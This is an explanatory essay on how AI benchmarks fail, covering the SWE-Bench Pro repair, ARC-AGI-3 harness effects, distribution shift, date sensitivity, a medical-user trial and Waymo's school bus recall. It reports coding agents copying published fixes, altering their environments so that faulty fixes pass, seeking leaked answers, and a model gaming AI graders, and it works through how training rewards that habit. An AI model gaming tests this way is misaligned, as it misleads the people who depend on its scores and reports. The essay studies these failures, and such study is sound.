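SWE-Bench Pro, released by Scale AI, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and many of the fixes involve several files. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. For 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem engineers found was that incomplete fixes could pass, which made the test easier rather than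 harder. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a repaired version, released in October. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, so the company was largely repairing its own benchmark. AI agents compared each task's instructions with its tests and official solution, and a language model examined failed attempts to see whether the model or the task was at fault. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flagged tasks. After a final review of the whole set, the team had repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, which left 642. The other 251 tasks changed only through improvements to the shared grading software.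 The 480 repaired or dropped tasks had these faults:

| Main fault | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tests required something the instructions didn't mention | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests missed part of the change or checked incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or the task's environment was faulty | 228 | 19 |
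| Other | 15 | 6 |

About half of the faults were in the grading software or the environment rather than the wording of the task. For example, the old software couldn't apply its tests if an agent had edited a file that the tests also changed. This fault alone caused 44 failed runs by two models.

When a task's instructions were faulty, the engineers corrected them or dropped the task, but never altered a test to match them. One task was to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions produced "Sample.app", and no system had solved the task. After the engineers added that the ".app" ending should be removed, all five systems tested solved it. In one of the dropped tasks, the tests for a new data store checked only how it handled errors, so a store that saved nothing would have passed.

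A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official solution, checked each revised set of instructions by solving the task from the new text alone. The team kept a revision only if this engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. The check is good evidence that the revised instructions are sufficient, but it can't show that the tests would reject every wrong solution.

### How well agents do without the answers

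During the repair, the team found that one leading model had copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked its access to GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or about two-thirds.

Some of the other 114 successes may have disappeared by chance, since an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. But chance is unlikely to explain most of the loss. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone would produce similar numbers of each.

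In the repaired version, an agent can't reach the internet while it works, except to connect to the model. The grading software then applies the agent's fix to a fresh copy of the project and tests it there. The fresh copy proved necessary because some agents had altered their working environment so that fixes passed when they shouldn't have. Those fixes failed in the fresh copy, which didn't include the alterations.

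Under these conditions, the best systems still solved almost everything. The team also reported results for 51 hard tasks, which they selected mainly because at least two of five model families had failed them. These are the scores of 6 of the 11 systems tested:

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
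| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus 5 failed only four tasks. A compromised benchmark is therefore weak evidence that models lack the ability it was meant to measure. On the old version, copying inflated some scores, but broken tasks also caused correct work to fail.

The 99.4% may still be somewhat too high. The official fixes were public before the models were released, so the models may have learned some of them in training, which blocking the internet can't undo. When OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro for contamination in February 2026, it found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The models in the October test are newer, though, and may have memorised more. The repairs may also have favoured Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The team looked for faulty tasks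 partly by studying those two models' failed runs, so it was more likely to find the faults that had lowered their scores.

Clear instructions also make the repaired tasks less like everyday work, where users often don't say what they want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. That is one writer's assessment of one model, but a benchmark that spells out every requirement would not reveal this weakness.

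### How automatic rewards can teach agents to look for answers

Developers also use tasks like SWE-bench's in post-training. An agent attempts a task many times, and a program rewards each attempt that passes the hidden tests. No person has to judge the work, so developers can do this on a very large scale. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to a reward. But passing the tests is only a stand-in for fixing the fault, and an agent that finds and copies the official fix gets the same reward. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, points out that a badly prepared training task may still contain that fix.

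Suppose an agent that works honestly on a hard task passes 10% of the time, while one that searches for the answer passes 60% of the time. At first the agent searches in only 5% of its attempts. If each pass earns a reward of 1, the average reward is

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.125.

A common training method strengthens behaviour that gets more reward than average and weakens behaviour that gets less. Searching for the answers gets a reward of 0.60, far above the average, and honest work gets 0.10, slightly below it. The agent will therefore search more often, even though it rarely did at first. On an easy task that it can solve honestly 95% of the time, searching would get less reward than honest work, and training would discourage it.

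The incentive to look up answers is strongest on hard tasks, which are also useful for training. An agent learns little from tasks it always or never solves, so developers prefer tasks near the limit of its ability. If some of those tasks contain leaked answers, the agent may learn to look for leaked answers in general, which would be a shortcut like a network's use of hospital markers on X-rays.

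In November 2026, Gui tested nine models on 20 tasks chosen for their difficulty, with three attempts at each. Nearly all the models tried to look up the answer on some tasks, though it wasn't available. A sample this small and difficult doesn't establish how often agents do this in ordinary work. Gui's explanation, that the models learned the habit from training tasks that leaked their answers, is plausible but untested.

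A programmer at work would be foolish to ignore a published fix. But looking one up during a benchmark invalidates the score, which is supposed to predict how the agent will do on faults that nobody has fixed yet. The agent may not know that the test forbids this. Gui cites other researchers who found that cutting off the internet did not stop agents from trying to find fixes, but telling them which sources were off limits made attempts less common.

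The more lasting remedy is to remove the answers from the training tasks, so that searching for them never earns a reward. Developers must also ensure that the tests reject incomplete work, because an agent can learn to exploit weak tests too. If another model's judgment determines the reward, the agent can learn to exploit that as well. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended.

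### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

An agent's score can also change a lot when the model and the tasks stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, but The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

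The score also depends on how many actions a player needs, since a player that understands a game should need fewer. ARC Prize set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public. It keeps the official test games private so that a model can't look up their solutions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of running the test. The standard setup is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information needed to play, but the model must write notes to remember its earlier thinking. The adapted setup uses the model developer's own memory features, which keep the model's internal reasoning from one step to the next and compress long conversations so the model can keep using them.

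In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz.

The detailed results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that much of the gap comes from memory. With the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the tester allowed. With the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning turned off. On games that the model solved with both setups, it used 49% less text in total with the adapted one. A model that must reconstruct its earlier thinking from notes has to do more work and is more likely to lose something important.

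### Whether adapted setups should count

The argument for counting the adapted score is that it is closer to how people use the model. A customer who pays for a model with built-in memory will normally leave the memory on, and a test without it would underestimate what the product can do. A safety test for dangerous abilities should also catch any that appear as soon as someone adds ordinary software. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024 for repeating its risk tests as setups improve. GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench had ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the setup.

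The argument against an adapted setup is that it makes comparisons between models unfair. If one company's model keeps its reasoning and another's must rely on notes, the difference between their scores may come from the software around them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, therefore runs every model on SWE-Bench Pro with the same setup, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general AI should be able to solve its games with the minimal setup.

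A setup can also contain human knowledge about the test. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built setup, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The setup's builders had evidently solved part of the first game for the model. This is much less of a concern with GPT-6 Astra's adapted setup, which had general memory features and no strategies for particular games.

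OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score as one of its main results. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected, using "harness" to mean the test setup. The title goes too far, since memory software can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by itself. But readers who compared the 99.9% with other models' standard scores would have overestimated Astra's lead. ARC Prize had published both scores on launch day, and its policy is to label each result with the setup that produced it.

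How much the setup matters depends on the model and the task. Dan and colleagues ran three models on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, each with the same three general-purpose setups. The gap between the best and worst setup was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were already solving more than 95% of the tasks, which left little room for a better setup to help. Kimi K3 also processed twice as much text per solved task with one setup as with another, although its scores with the two were within two points of each other.

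A score is therefore more useful to a buyer if it comes from a setup like the one they plan to use. Comparing the models themselves requires results from a shared setup, though that setup may suit some models better than others.

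## Changed inputs and current models, 2025 to 2026

By late 2026 the best models could fix almost every fault in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, yet models from several companies miscounted the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Current models' training data cover far more kinds of input than a pneumonia detector's, so distribution shift may reduce their accuracy less. The remaining effect is hard to measure because researchers first have to establish that an input is new to the model.

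### Why "outside the training data" is hard to establish

The researchers who tested pneumonia detectors knew which hospitals had supplied the training X-rays, so they could be sure that X-rays from another hospital came from a new source. Developers of language models usually keep their training data secret, and even they can't list every situation described in so much text. A question that seems unusual to a researcher may resemble thousands of pages on the web.

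Measuring how far two collections of text differ is also hard. Importance weights require an estimate of how often each input occurs in training and in use, but most prompts longer than a few words occur only once. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, point out that earlier tests of language models mostly assumed a shift without measuring it. Yuan and colleagues found that some of those shifts were too mild to be much of a test, according to tairc's *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use*.

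Researchers can avoid part of the problem by changing one thing, such as the wording of a question or the group of users, and checking whether the model does worse. This shows whether the change affects performance, though it doesn't prove that the new inputs were missing from the training data.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) used this approach in *Humanity's First Exam* on questions that most people find easy. They wrote questions about counting objects, reading text in pictures, following arrows and reordering letters, and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants that changed details such as names or layout but required the same reasoning, and kept only those that some model also failed.

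Four people answered each original question without tools, and the team dropped it unless at least three were right. After a check for ambiguous questions and wrong answers, 136 groups of four questions remained, 544 questions in all. These are the results for the five best of the 18 models tested, and for two others:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|
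| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same models averaged 86% in the second column, which counts a group of four questions as correct only if the model answers each question correctly four times.

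Small error rates add up quickly. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. This matches the models' average only by coincidence, because Kelly and colleagues required 16 right answers. On the same assumption, the chance of that would be 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%.

The best models beat 61% because their errors are not independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and it answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four tries. It therefore got nearly every question either always right or always wrong, so asking it again would rarely reveal a mistake. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

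A model that failed one question in a group could usually do the task. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any mistakes had them all on a single question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the 18 models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that variant and 11 on the other three questions combined. A small change in the input can therefore cause many models to fail at once. However, people answered only the original questions, so that variant may be harder for people too.

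An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, and a second judge put the figure at 72%. Longer reasoning helped little with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a famous puzzle whose details the team had changed. Giving the standard solution is the same kind of shortcut that X-ray networks learned.

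These figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the team chose questions that models had already got wrong. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished writing the questions, so the team did not select questions against those models. The results also don't show that people are more reliable. On the original questions in the final set, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, and nobody asked them the same question repeatedly. In the wider pool of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones, where models do worst, so someone who judges a model by what they find easy may trust it on tasks it does badly.

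### How real prompts change

Unlike Kelly and colleagues, who wrote their own variations, Seegmiller and Preum studied changes that occurred naturally. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for letting researchers use their data. They divided the English prompts in three ways: into 12 periods, eight groups of users based on when they joined and how much they wrote, and nine places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

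To measure how much the prompts differed, the researchers used MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two collections of text are alike and close to 0 when they have little in common. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. The average was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between places. In a small sample that they read themselves, later prompts were often longer, with detailed instructions about format. Heavy users tended to reuse templates, while occasional users asked about a wider range of subjects.

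The researchers then trained small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts from one setting and tested them in another. Each model's opponent was a copy of the same base model trained on prompts from the test setting. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers and picked a winner or declared a tie:

| What changed | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% |
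| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum report an "average loss" of 73%, the average of the figures in the first column. This is the share of comparisons that a model lost to a better-prepared model, not a fall in accuracy. A model can lose a comparison with an answer that is only slightly worse. Two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so the result for time is a modest disadvantage of 7 points. The disadvantage tended to grow as the training prompts got older.

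The results for user groups and places are much more lopsided than those for time periods, and the measured shift doesn't explain them well. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the models lost twice as often in the user-group comparisons. One likely reason is that the two models in each time comparison shared some of their training period, because the rival was trained on all prompts up to the test month. Templates may also have helped the rivals in the other comparisons. The researchers removed identical prompts, but a heavy user's template with a few words changed could appear in both the rival's training data and the test.

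The experiment therefore applies best to a company that trains a small model for one group of customers and then offers it to another group. It didn't test leading assistants, which have far more varied post-training data.

### Changing only the date

A prompt can also change without the user doing anything, because the system prompt often contains the current date. The date is useful for answering a question about Vietnam's provinces, but it should not affect the answer to a school arithmetic problem.

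*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on the same questions once with each date in 2024. On GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates averaged 7.75 points and reached 14 points for the larger version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The average gap was 4.8 points on HumanEval's programming problems and 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions. The order of models on a leaderboard could also change from one day to the next.

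The 14 points are an extreme, because the best and worst of about 365 scores will be far apart even if most are close together. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 7.75 points between the best and worst dates corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) compared pairs of dates between 2024 and 2026 to measure a more typical difference. In half of their combinations of model and benchmark, the score differed by an average of 2.3 points or less.

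Zahran and colleagues found that a typical change of date switched 6.6% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse, but these overall differences were small because most of the switches cancelled out. A hospital or bank that records which questions a model gets wrong could therefore get a noticeably different list the next day.

In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, no date gave consistently better scores. A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The answers that changed were mostly ones the model had been unsure about. Rewording the instructions had about as much effect as changing the date, so the models are sensitive to irrelevant details in general. GPT-5.1 was also affected, and its scores on one benchmark varied by up to 4 points within a week.

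Testers can remove this source of variation by fixing the date in the prompt and reporting it. None of the 11 widely used testing programs and leaderboards that Zahran and colleagues examined did so by default. Fixing the date makes a test repeatable, but it doesn't make the model more consistent for customers, whose prompts contain a new date every day.

### Medical models and the people who use them

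Tests of medical knowledge usually give a model a complete, well-written description of a case, but a patient may leave out the most important symptom. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance.

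The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than those who didn't, and no better at choosing what to do.

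The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario. One reason is that people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also responded inconsistently. When two people described symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

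An even larger loss came when people had to decide which of the models' suggestions to accept. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right. Participants' final lists were hardly more accurate, at 39%, so people were not good at picking out the right suggestions.

Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored over 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones.

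The participants were acting out a scenario, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more or less carefully. The three models are also old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Only another trial with real users could show whether that helps the public. Bean and colleagues recommend such trials before any public release in healthcare.

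### Robotaxis and school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo taxi passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Because Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by then and were adding about two million a week, NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been other such incidents.

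Texas officials counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses from the start of the school year to early December, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says the cars would stop or begin to stop in response to the buses, then drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

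In a statement quoted in techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, Waymo defended its overall record by saying that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure could be correct without measuring how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the illegal passes would not have added any crashes to the company's record. Encounters with stopped school buses are also a tiny part of all driving. A rare weakness is hard to see in an average over 100 million miles, just as face-analysis programs' mistakes on darker-skinned women were hard to see in their overall error rates.

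Waymo said that every car had the new software by 17 November 2025 and that the update had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). But the incidents continued, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining two from January 2026 in Austin, along with similar ones there. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had fixed the defect in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

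Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Later changes may have worked, but those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car gets a citation only if someone records the offence. The investigators have not yet published a cause, so it is unclear whether the cars had too few examples of school buses in training or followed a badly designed rule.

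### Staged release and testing on local cases

A company can respond to these problems by testing a system on its own cases before relying on it, and releasing it to a few users or places first. According to tairc, NIST recommends testing in realistic conditions, recording a system's intended use, and monitoring it after release. The essay adds that a company should define the conditions its tests cover, such as English articles below a certain length, and test again before using the system outside them.

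There is good evidence that local tests find failures that general ones miss. Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model and Bean and colleagues' experiment with real users both did so. There is less evidence about how much harm local tests prevent. Local adjustment may have helped Epic's newer model do better than the old one, but Epic changed its definition of sepsis at the same time. Seegmiller and Preum's results support training on local data, at least for small models.

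The main argument for staged release is that it can reveal a fault while causing fewer mistakes than a full release. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and makes a serious mistake in one case out of 1,000, and the company needs two weeks to notice and correct the fault. A full release would cause about 140 serious mistakes in that time, while a release to 5% of users would cause about seven. The smaller release would still cover 7,000 cases, so the mistake would almost certainly occur at least once. But a mistake that happens once in a million cases would probably not occur in the same trial.

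A trial also has to include the conditions the system will meet after release. Employees who volunteer to try a new chatbot may write clearer prompts than the colleagues who get it later, and a robotaxi trial in July would meet few school buses. If a company finds a gap after release, it can narrow the system's use until it has a fix. Waymo did this twice in 2026. It tightened its weather limits after finding that cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and, according to NHTSA, it restricted freeway driving because cars might enter closed construction zones. For school buses, it relied on the software update. The Austin school district says Waymo refused its request to keep cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times.
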